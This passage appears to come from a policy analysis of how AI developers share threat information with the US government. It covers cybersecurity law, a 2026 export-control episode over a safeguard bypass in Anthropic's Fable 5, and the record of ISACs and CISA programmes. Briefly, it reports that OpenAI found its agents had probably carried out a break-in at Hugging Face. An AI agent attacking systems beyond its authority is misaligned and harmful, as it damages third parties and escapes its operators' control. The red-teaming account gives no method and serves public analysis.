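Most of the pressure on Congress has been for a longer extension. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts through 2035. The House put such an extension into its annual defence bill. That bill would also define AI and update the rules for sharing, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A definition of AI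 alone wouldn't settle whether a safeguard bypass counts as a cyber threat indicator. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long-term extension because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

It's unclear how much the uncertainty has reduced sharing. CNAS quotes a legislative staff member who estimated that letting the Act expire could reduce the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 percent. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The two statements don't directly conflict, because the staff member was predicting the effect of a full expiry and Daniel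 was describing a year in which the Act was mostly in force.

A lapse in the Act may threaten new AI arrangements more than established ones. In July 2026 several industry associations told House leaders that the Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, depended on the Act's protections. The associations had an interest in making a lapse sound serious, but according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), they attributed this claim to the administration. The clearinghouse needs companies to report software flaws quickly. If the Act lapsed, a company's lawyers might hold a report back until Congress acted, leaving the flaw unfixed in the meantime.

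### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

In 2002 Congress created a programme that offers another form of protection, so that companies could tell the government about weaknesses in power stations, water systems and other essential services. It has no expiry date, so it would continue if the 2015 Act lapsed.

A company sends the information voluntarily to CISA with a statement asking for protection. If CISA accepts it as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, FOIA and state open-records laws don't apply to it. Officials can use it only for limited purposes, such as protecting infrastructure or investigating a crime, and an official who knowingly discloses it without permission can go to prison. Unlike under the 2015 Act, if the company acted in good faith, nobody may use the submitted information directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent.

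The controller finding would be a good candidate for coverage by the programme. The U.S. Code's definition of critical infrastructure information includes security tests, estimates of vulnerability, and past or planned repairs, if the information isn't normally public. A waterworks is plainly critical infrastructure. The programme might also cover the model's success rate against controllers, since the rate helps show how well waterworks could resist an attack.

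The programme is less useful for information about what happens inside an AI company. A developer would have to show that its research network, for example, was critical infrastructure or closely connected to it. A bypass that produces instructions for a biological weapon has no obvious connection to critical infrastructure. A memo sent only to CAISI wouldn't qualify, because the Department of Homeland Security runs the programme.

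The ban on use in lawsuits covers only what the developer submitted. A hospital suing the developer could still demand its internal files or question its engineers under oath.

### Do developers already have enough protection?

A sceptic could argue that developers already have most of the legal protection they need. *Argus Leader* covers most confidential test results, a separate statement of facts keeps privileged documents out of government files, and the 2015 Act covers ordinary break-ins as written. On this view, a company that cites legal risk could be using it as an excuse to hide bad news.

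Daniel partly supports this view. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". But he also wants Congress to update them, particularly for distillation, and he co-wrote the CNAS piece calling for reform. Even if the argument is good, a developer's lawyer has to consider what will happen if a judge rejects it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all made testing agreements with the US government despite the gaps in the law, which gives the sceptic some further support. Legal risk hasn't stopped these developers from cooperating, although the agreements don't show what their lawyers told them to leave out.

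The sceptic's case is strong for attack indicators and specific software flaws, at least while the 2015 Act is in force. It is weaker for an agent's mistakes and tests of whether a model can help make weapons. CAISI can promise to keep the results of such a test confidential, and FOIA will usually allow this, but a court could still order the developer to produce its own copy.

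## Why might developers distrust what government does with the information?

The law limits what officials may do with information a developer shares, but leaves them a lot of discretion. They can restrict a model after learning of a flaw in it, keep a flaw in other software secret so that spies can use it, or take a company's information and give little back. Developers have some grounds for all three worries. However, the most dramatic recent case, in which the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, did not start with anything Anthropic is known to have told officials.

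### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a safeguard bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day, adding that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon. But a Politico source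 said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*.

On 12 June senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and pressed him to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He argued that the bypass was narrow and that the officials had misunderstood it. The two sides disagree on how quickly he came to the phone. Officials said they were first told he was at a wellness retreat, which the company called "absolutely false".

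The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline and then imposed export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

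### An unusual use of export controls

Export controls normally govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has fairly regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier use against a particular frontier model. According to the Miami Herald, the department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying the letter.

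It isn't clear that the law allowed this. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, whereas the letter covered all foreign nationals. It's also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone in Paris who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might copy the model through distillation. According to the essay, this argument probably wouldn't work, because under the department's own guidance, potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on 23 June.

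Other developers had little way of knowing what might prompt a similar letter to them. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Commerce to ask what evidence it had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, and whether it had given the developer a chance to fix the problem (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision because the law didn't require it.

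### How serious was the bypass?

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the bypass got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company ran the same tests on other models, including some much weaker ones. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards blocked as a precaution.

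Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but an outside expert broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said she appeared to be the only outsider to have read Amazon's paper. In comments quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, she said the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws and needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into test scripts. She thought the result should never have led to export controls.

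Officials quoted in the press talked more about Anthropic's conduct. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to their concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" (NDTV, *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*). Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass (relayed by Financial Express, *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*). That would help explain the rush, but Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said nobody in the White House had raised it with the company.

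Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about "any malicious activity", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company also promised to notify officials of significant bypasses and to send them its threat reports before publication.

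### Did Anthropic's own information count against it?

Anthropic says the report that set off the episode came from Amazon, and its timeline doesn't mention Anthropic briefing the government on the bypass. But Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

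Both accounts could be true, since Amazon's warning may have prompted officials to look at an evaluation they already had. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. If CAISI's findings from those tests helped to justify the order, Anthropic's cooperation was used against it, though nobody has shown that this happened. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's tests would be an odd basis for a ban.

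So the episode suggests that a company can't control what officials do with a warning, but it is poor evidence that the government punishes companies for what they share. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that the problem extended to all frontier models, yet the order applied to two models from a company in which Amazon had invested heavily.

A developer could even conclude that it should share more. Officials heard about the bypass from someone else, and Anthropic then had a few hours to convince them that it was minor. A company that reports a bypass first can include its own comparison with other models, and officials can check it before anyone sets a deadline.

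### Quarrels about other subjects

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when this happened, because it didn't want the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Amodei refused to compromise. In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

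The courts have split over the designation, which the Pentagon made under two rules. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about the other rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

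The appeals court saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that its actions mattered more than its motives. The majority cited the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use them to stop the model from doing military work. Every developer builds in such restrictions, and agencies want to know how they work. After this ruling, a cautious lawyer might ask whether the government could later use a detailed explanation of a safeguard to argue that the company is an unreliable supplier. However, the ruling doesn't show that Anthropic revealed anything in confidence, and developers often describe such restrictions in public.

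The quarrel may have affected the events of June, since Nolan reports that it had deepened hostility to Anthropic among the administration's technology officials. That doesn't prove they would have treated another company more gently. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. But Anthropic had received an order rather than a request, and developers may suspect that OpenAI was treated differently because it had good relations with the government.

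A developer's dispute with one agency is harder to contain because agencies overlap. When Anthropic briefs the NSA, for example, it is briefing part of the Defense Department, which blacklisted the company.

Investigations create a similar problem, because a developer under investigation will probably have its lawyers read whatever it sends to any part of the government. In September 2026 Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had found that its agents had probably carried out the attack. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the disclosure can't have caused it. Hawley's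 inquiry did concern an incident that OpenAI had disclosed, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so staying silent might only have delayed the questions.

### Agencies that both defend and spy

The US government uses the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether an agency such as the NSA should get a software flaw repaired or keep it for spying. The White House published rules for the process in November 2017.

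Under those rules, an agency that learns of a flaw not yet publicly known reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other participating agencies, which include the CIA and the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. They have five working days to agree or object. If they can't settle an objection, a board of their representatives decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how valuable it is for intelligence. When the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. It reconsiders every year the flaws it has kept secret.

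Defenders have a say in this process, but outsiders can't check how much they influence its decisions. The Director of National Intelligence has reported that the process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many the government kept secret. The rules also make exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with partners.

The best-known failure predates the published rules. According to The Washington Post, the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread worldwide, disrupting British hospitals and other organizations. In January 2020, by contrast, the NSA publicly announced that it had reported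 a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft.

In the controller case, a developer can protect itself fairly easily by telling the manufacturer before or when it tells the government. The NSA might still use the flaw until waterworks install the fix, but it can't stop the manufacturer from writing one. This doesn't work as well for a weakness in widely used cryptography, which has no single manufacturer and may take years to replace. In December, the NSA called for faster encryption changes on classified and military networks. A defender would be expected to do this, but an agency that also hoped to read other countries' messages would have protected its own networks first too.

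Older technology companies have their own reasons to be wary. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, began giving journalists secret documents about the agency's surveillance. Some described how it obtained users' data from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple under legal orders. That October The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had also secretly tapped the cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, even though both companies were already answering the government's legal demands for data.

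Technology companies responded to the disclosures by encrypting much more. Google sped up work on encrypting traffic between its data centres, and Microsoft's chief lawyer compared government snooping to an "advanced persistent threat", a term security staff normally use for hostile states. In 2015 Apple and Dropbox publicly opposed the information-sharing bill that became the 2015 Act, citing privacy. This is some evidence that the disclosures made companies warier of sharing, although their customers' anger gave them a commercial reason to say so in public.

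The disclosures also damaged trust in NIST, where CAISI now sits. They revived suspicions that the NSA had put a secret weakness into a NIST standard for generating random numbers, and NIST withdrew the method. So a developer that prefers CAISI because it is a civilian body may still ask what information will reach the NSA.

### Why agencies return so little

A developer can usually tell an agency what it knows in an ordinary email, but the agency often can't reply the same way. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a foreign group plans to steal a company's model weights. Repeating the message could show the group that someone is reading its communications, so the NSA classifies it. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know can then read it, in a secure room or on a secure network. If nobody at the company qualifies, the NSA might only tell the company to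 watch a certain network address. Its engineers could block the address, but they wouldn't learn who is behind it or what they want.

Hersman (2026), who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for a new centre to exchange classified threat information. She expects that clearing company staff will stay slow and that few people will have clearances, all of them US citizens. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, so the person who best understands a safeguard may never be allowed to see the intelligence about people trying to break it. Hersman mentions that agencies can already ease this problem by writing a "tear line" version of a report, which leaves out whatever would reveal the source, or by lowering a report's classification once it is less sensitive.

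The imbalance is real but easy to exaggerate. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for classified intelligence in 2025, which suggests that they weren't getting as much as they wanted. But both also got help from government testers, which doesn't depend on giving many people security clearances. The worry applies mainly to attack indicators and internal security details, where a company most needs to know what a foreign state is planning.

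### The government's case

Officials are responsible for public safety, so they can't leave the decision to a company that profits from keeping its model on sale. In June 2026 Anthropic had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and had filed to sell shares to the public. Bessent, whose department oversees the financial system, had received a warning from a major technology company about a model whose developer had called its underlying abilities too dangerous for general release. If Bessent had accepted Amodei's assurances and somebody had then used the bypass against a bank, most people would have blamed Bessent at least partly.

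A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny also has reasons to cite distrust of government. The objection that an agency might act on what it learns would apply to almost any inspection. An agency that promised never to restrict a model because of shared information would be giving up part of its job.

Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Even thezvi, who ridiculed the technical case, thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked. The stronger complaint is therefore about how the government acted. Except perhaps in a true emergency, officials would lose little by putting their concerns in writing and telling the company what would satisfy them.

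### Have companies changed what they share?

Several writers expect the events of June to make developers less open with the government. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn that officials may regulate what they hear about and miss what developers hide. They argue that executives who learned their next model had dangerous biological abilities "might think twice" about telling the administration. Hersman says that trust is "running low". Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports growing concern among developers and their customers about government intervention. These inferences are reasonable, but none of the sources documents a company withholding something it would previously have shared.

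Better evidence would come from comparing the number, timing and detail of each developer's warnings to agencies before and after June. A drop at several companies at once, or shorter periods of pre-release access, would suggest that the Anthropic order had discouraged sharing. Internal emails or sworn testimony that an executive withheld a finding because of that order would be stronger evidence. No such figures or documents appear to be public. The figures would also be hard to interpret, because models were improving quickly, which gave companies more to report, and the executive order of 2 June had just created new channels for reporting it.

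The public evidence weakly suggests more sharing. Anthropic made its new promises on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, so they may reflect the government's leverage more than the company's trust. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they didn't follow the voluntary process. Under such pressure, a company might hand over more information but volunteer less of what officials don't know to ask for.

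The December disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses is stronger evidence. By then, Anthropic had lost access to its own models for over two weeks and lost an appeal against the Pentagon, and OpenAI was under investigation. Both say they promptly told the government anyway. But a finding that threatens the security of the whole internet is about the hardest to justify keeping secret. Distrust would be more likely to affect the reporting of minor bypasses and near-misses that nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about.

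## What does the record of cybersecurity information sharing show?

Companies had reasons to keep quiet about network break-ins long before frontier AI existed. Since the late 1990s, governments have encouraged banks, utilities and defence contractors to tell officials and one another about attacks. Some of these arrangements have lasted for decades, but a large automated one run by CISA lost almost two-thirds of its participants in four years, and economists had already predicted part of the trouble.

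### Why companies share too little

A company can use what others share without contributing anything itself, which economists call free riding. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) showed how this could happen even between two companies that don't profit when hackers attack the other. In the paper's model, each company decides how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share, and sharing costs nothing. Each wants to minimise its security spending plus its expected losses from break-ins, so it stops spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

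The simplest version of the model treats a dollar's worth of shared knowledge as a perfect substitute for a dollar of a company's own spending. Suppose two companies would each spend $100,000 on security without sharing. If each shares half of what it learns, each can spend about $67,000 and be just as secure, because it gets the equivalent of $33,000 from the other.

If the first company stops sharing, the second has to spend $100,000 again. Half of that still benefits the first company, which can cut its own spending to $50,000, saving about $17,000 by withholding. The second company gains nothing by continuing to share, and if it stops too, both spend $100,000 again. Gordon and colleagues prove that when companies choose freely how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. A company that shares lets its partner spend less on security, and the partner then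 has less knowledge to give back.

The model also shows that sharing doesn't always make companies more secure. In one of the paper's examples, a company that receives shared information cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a break-in rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The company still benefits because it saves more than its expected losses increase. A government might not like this result, since a break-in can also harm people whose losses the company doesn't count.

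Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member of a sharing group for the losses that other members suffer, minus a fixed rebate. A company that withheld a useful warning would then pay for some of the damage. But the group would have to verify every loss and know how much each company's spending reduces the risk, which no real group is likely to manage. Gordon and colleagues also mention subsidies for companies that share, government-backed insurance and regulation, and warn that badly designed incentives could encourage break-ins.

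Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that competition can encourage companies to share. Their model has two companies selling similar products, such as two online payment services. If the first tells the second about an attack, customers trust the second service more and it can raise its prices. The first can then raise its own prices without losing as many customers. The more alike the products are, the more both companies gain from this weaker price competition, and the more they share.

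That result depends on sharing making customers more willing to buy. If it makes them less willing, neither company shares anything. Sharing also becomes less attractive if security costs grow with sales, because a rival that learns how to cut those costs can charge less. Even under favourable assumptions, each company shares less than would maximise the two companies' joint profits, and still less than would be best for society. Gal-Or and Ghose want governments to encourage coordination on security but stop members from using it to fix prices.

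Their model also includes the risk that shared information leaks, and they give a real example. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing the company's reports of software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. The company cut ties with the centre.

Neither paper measured how much companies share, and both called for better evidence. Gordon and colleagues cited a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it told an ISAC.

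### When is sharing worth it for the company?

A simple calculation can bring together free riding and the commercial and legal risks of sharing. A company that cares only about money should share when

*its own gain > handling cost + (chance of a leak or penalty × the resulting loss)*

All the numbers in this example are invented. An intruder tries to steal a developer's model weights and fails. The developer could send CISA a detailed account of the attack, and CISA's analysts might spot something the developer's engineers missed. That chance is worth $60,000 to the developer. Preparing the account would take $20,000 of engineers' and lawyers' time. There is also a 2 percent chance that the account will leak or lead to a penalty, costing the developer $5 million, so the expected loss is $100,000. Sharing would therefore leave the developer $60,000 worse off on average.

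Suppose forty other companies could use the account to block the same attack, and each would gain $50,000. Together they would gain $2 million, or $1.94 million after subtracting the developer's $60,000 loss. Sharing the account would therefore benefit the public even though it would be bad for the developer. The table shows how three changes would affect the developer.

| Change | Own gain | Handling cost | Expected loss | Result for the developer |
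|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | −$60,000 |
| Legal cover and better security cut the chance of harm to 0.5 percent | $60,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | +$15,000 |
| Software does most of the paperwork | $60,000 | $2,000 | $100,000 | −$42,000 |
| CISA sends back much better intelligence | $150,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | +$30,000 |

Intelligence that a developer receives counts as a gain from sharing only if the developer wouldn't have received it anyway. If CISA sends the same warnings to everyone, a company can read them without contributing anything. But if an agency withholds a warning to punish a company for not contributing, it may leave that company's customers exposed.

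The result also depends on what the developer shares. If it sends only the attacker's network address, a leak might cost it a few thousand dollars, and software can send the address automatically. Sharing could then be worthwhile even if the developer gets very little back. The possible loss is much larger if it shares a method of getting around its safeguards. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so a cautious lawyer might assume 5 percent where an engineer would assume 1 percent, and they could disagree about whether to share the same report.

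### Industry groups

In 1998 President Clinton issued a directive that encouraged industries running critical infrastructure to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Banks set up theirs, called FS-ISAC, the next year. Members pay fees and mark each report they send with a colour that shows how widely it may be shared. Red, for instance, means that only the people in that exchange may see it.

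Finance is usually considered the strongest case for ISACs. From September 2012, hackers repeatedly flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic so that customers couldn't log in. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over the attacks. Banks exchanged details through FS-ISAC during the campaign, about three years before Congress passed the 2015 Act. Because the attackers moved from bank to bank, what one bank learned could help the next, though no one knows how much downtime the exchange prevented.

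Banks have unusually good reasons to cooperate. They owe one another money every day, and customers who lose confidence in one bank may start to worry about the others. Sharing a list of malicious addresses also reveals nothing about how a bank prices its loans. Regulators have added some pressure. In November 2014 a council of federal banking regulators recommended that the institutions they supervise join FS-ISAC, and banks can't easily ignore this advice because the same regulators inspect them.

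By 2016 FS-ISAC had thousands of members, and eight of the largest American banks wanted a smaller group as well. They formed a separate centre to study threats to the whole financial system and to work more closely with the government, but kept using FS-ISAC for routine warnings. The banks presumably found some subjects too sensitive or too specialised to share with thousands of members.

An information-sharing group may serve its members well and still tell the government very little. For example, bankers might have been pleased that their ISAC knew about the ILOVEYOU virus early, even though the ISAC didn't alert the government directly.

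The electricity industry's ISAC belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also enforces reliability rules and can penalise power companies. A company that described a security failure to the ISAC might therefore be giving evidence to its regulator. To address this, the corporation separates the ISAC from its enforcement staff and forbids ISAC employees to pass on what members tell them.

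The same ISAC manages a programme that lets power companies benefit from classified intelligence without seeing it. Participating companies install sensors that copy data about traffic entering and leaving their networks. Analysts at a national laboratory compare the data with what the government knows about foreign hackers, including classified information, and send the companies warnings they can use. A developer might accept a similar arrangement for the network around its model weights, though it would have to trust the laboratory with a continuous record of its traffic.

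Other industries have had less success. Gal-Or and Ghose reported in 2005 that some had no fully established ISAC and that participation was mixed in those that did. Gordon and colleagues blamed a lack of incentives, since joining an ISAC and reporting to it were voluntary. CNAS credits the 2015 Act with helping ISACs grow, and cites a 2025 letter in which banks, power companies and technology companies said the Act had meaningfully improved their response to large attacks. The letter gives the opinion of groups that benefit from the Act's protections, and it does not measure the improvement.

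### Automated Indicator Sharing

In 2016 CISA began running Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets computers exchange warnings directly. If a company's software detects a malicious network address, it can send the address to CISA in a standard format. The service checks for personal information, hides the sender's identity and passes the warning to other participants, whose software can block the address. People need to step in only if the automatic check finds possible personal information.

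The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to findings by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general that The Record reported in 2024, even though the service should appeal to companies because it reduces handling costs and operates under the 2015 Act. The inspector general's next review, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found a further drop and then a small recovery. The table gives that review's figures for participants and for what they shared, which include both indicators and defensive measures.

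| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Volume fell in 2022 mostly because one federal participant, which had been supplying about 9 million items, stopped. It rose in 2024 mostly because of one cybersecurity platform that joined in March. The platform supplied 89 percent of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The totals combine the collections, so an item that appears in two of them probably counts twice.

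Even when participation was rising, the service's information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to the inspector general's review of 2019 and 2020, as reported in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system under 2015* (2024). CISA later began scoring each item so that participants could filter out those likely to cause false alarms.

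CISA officials told the inspector general that sorting the shared information was a bigger problem than its volume. A hospital, for example, wants to know which of a million addresses belong to people who attack hospitals, and its equipment may have room for only some of the addresses. Many commercial security products don't fully support the service's format. Some federal agencies didn't want to share outside the government, and others thought they had nothing unique to offer.

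The inspector general also blamed CISA for not doing enough to recruit participants. The reviewers approached 135 organisations, but only 10, all of them private, gave any feedback. Those 10 said the service was useful, though organisations that had stopped using it were probably less likely to answer. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

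CISA had even less success with classified indicators. It shared 2,315 classified items with a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023 and none in 2024, having concluded that the successes didn't justify the technology and staff required. This is a warning for developers that want classified intelligence, although a list of secret network addresses is very different from a briefing on a foreign service's plan to steal a particular model.

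The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, takes a more favourable view of the 2015 Act as a whole. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that policies and actions under the Act had "positively contributed" to sharing, citing the tools agencies had built and their compliance with the Act's rules on privacy, classification and timeliness. It didn't estimate how many attacks the shared information had stopped. According to MeriTalk, GAO had also asked CISA to assess whether the government had the right mix of centralised and separate sharing methods, and whether to retire any of them.

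### Working directly with agency analysts

CISA started the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 so that companies and agencies could plan for attacks together as well as exchange warnings about them. The first members included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, AT&T and the security company CrowdStrike. Their analysts could discuss a threat with officials in shared chat channels while still working out what it was.

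The collaborative had an early test in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free piece of software inside thousands of other products. Many organisations didn't know they were using it. CISA brought members together to compare what they were seeing, and published a list of affected products that outsiders could add to. In July 2022, a government review board reported that it knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw. The board couldn't tell how much the collaborative had contributed to this, since security staff around the world were fixing the same flaw. It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or more.

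An information-sharing group needs government analysts who can respond at any hour when a company's engineers report something unusual. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and the end of CIPAC the same year made joint planning meetings harder to hold.

The NSA opened its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in 2020 to work with defence contractors, and later put its AI Security Center there. The building is outside the agency's secure campus, so people without clearances can visit. Contractors can get several free services, including a filter that stops their computers from connecting to sites the NSA knows to be malicious. The filter protects the contractor immediately, and the NSA learns which companies hackers are targeting.

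The centre also works with large technology companies. In May 2023 the NSA and its partners published a warning about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had broken into American infrastructure. They thanked Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several security companies for their help, so companies that compete for customers were evidently willing to contribute to the same warning.

Defence contractors have more reason to cooperate than most companies. The Pentagon is their customer, and its contracts generally require them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. A small manufacturer of aircraft parts may have no security team, so a free filter from the NSA can help it a lot. A frontier developer has its own security engineers and would probably gain more from intelligence about who is targeting it than from a filter.

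Britain launched its Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership (CiSP) in March 2013, after a pilot with companies in industries such as finance, defence and energy. It was an online forum where members could post what they had seen and ask whether others had seen it too. Applicants needed a sponsor, such as a government department or an existing member. Once admitted, they could post without revealing their names to other members. Analysts from government and industry looked for patterns and sent out warnings. CiSP became part of the National Cyber Security Centre when the centre opened in 2016.

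CiSP let companies talk to one another and to officials in the same place, which avoided some of the delay of sending everything through an agency. The National Cyber Security Centre's first annual review, in 2017, reported growing use of the platform, but it is hard to tell from usage figures whether members avoided attacks that hit other companies.

### What do participation counts leave out?

InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private organisations, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to more than 6,700 by February 2003, according to figures cited by Gal-Or and Ghose. These figures don't show how many members contributed information, and Gordon and colleagues, writing during that growth, still thought InfraGard lacked good incentives to share.

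More members can also mean more leaks. In December 2022 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a hacker had joined InfraGard by posing as the head of a financial company and copied contact details for more than 80,000 members. The FBI had supposedly vetted the applicant. A group of eight banks whose staff know one another would be harder to join under a false name.

Counting warnings has a different weakness, because it treats a warning as successful sharing even if the recipient does nothing. Before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, the body responsible for the English health service's computer systems had told hospitals to install the fix that would have stopped it. Many hadn't done so when the attack came.

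Better measures would include how long a warning takes to reach someone who can use it, how often recipients change something because of it, and whether they already had the information from another source. The best evaluation would compare similar organisations that did and didn't receive the same warning. None of the evaluations described here did this, so the evidence for what works comes mostly from comparing very different programmes.

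### Which conditions went with success?

Legal protection seems to help, but Automated Indicator Sharing still lost most of its participants while the 2015 Act was in force, and banks had already exchanged details of the 2012 attacks before the Act existed. The separation between the electricity ISAC and its parent's enforcement staff may reassure a member more than protection from lawsuits, because it keeps information from the specific people the member doesn't want to inform.

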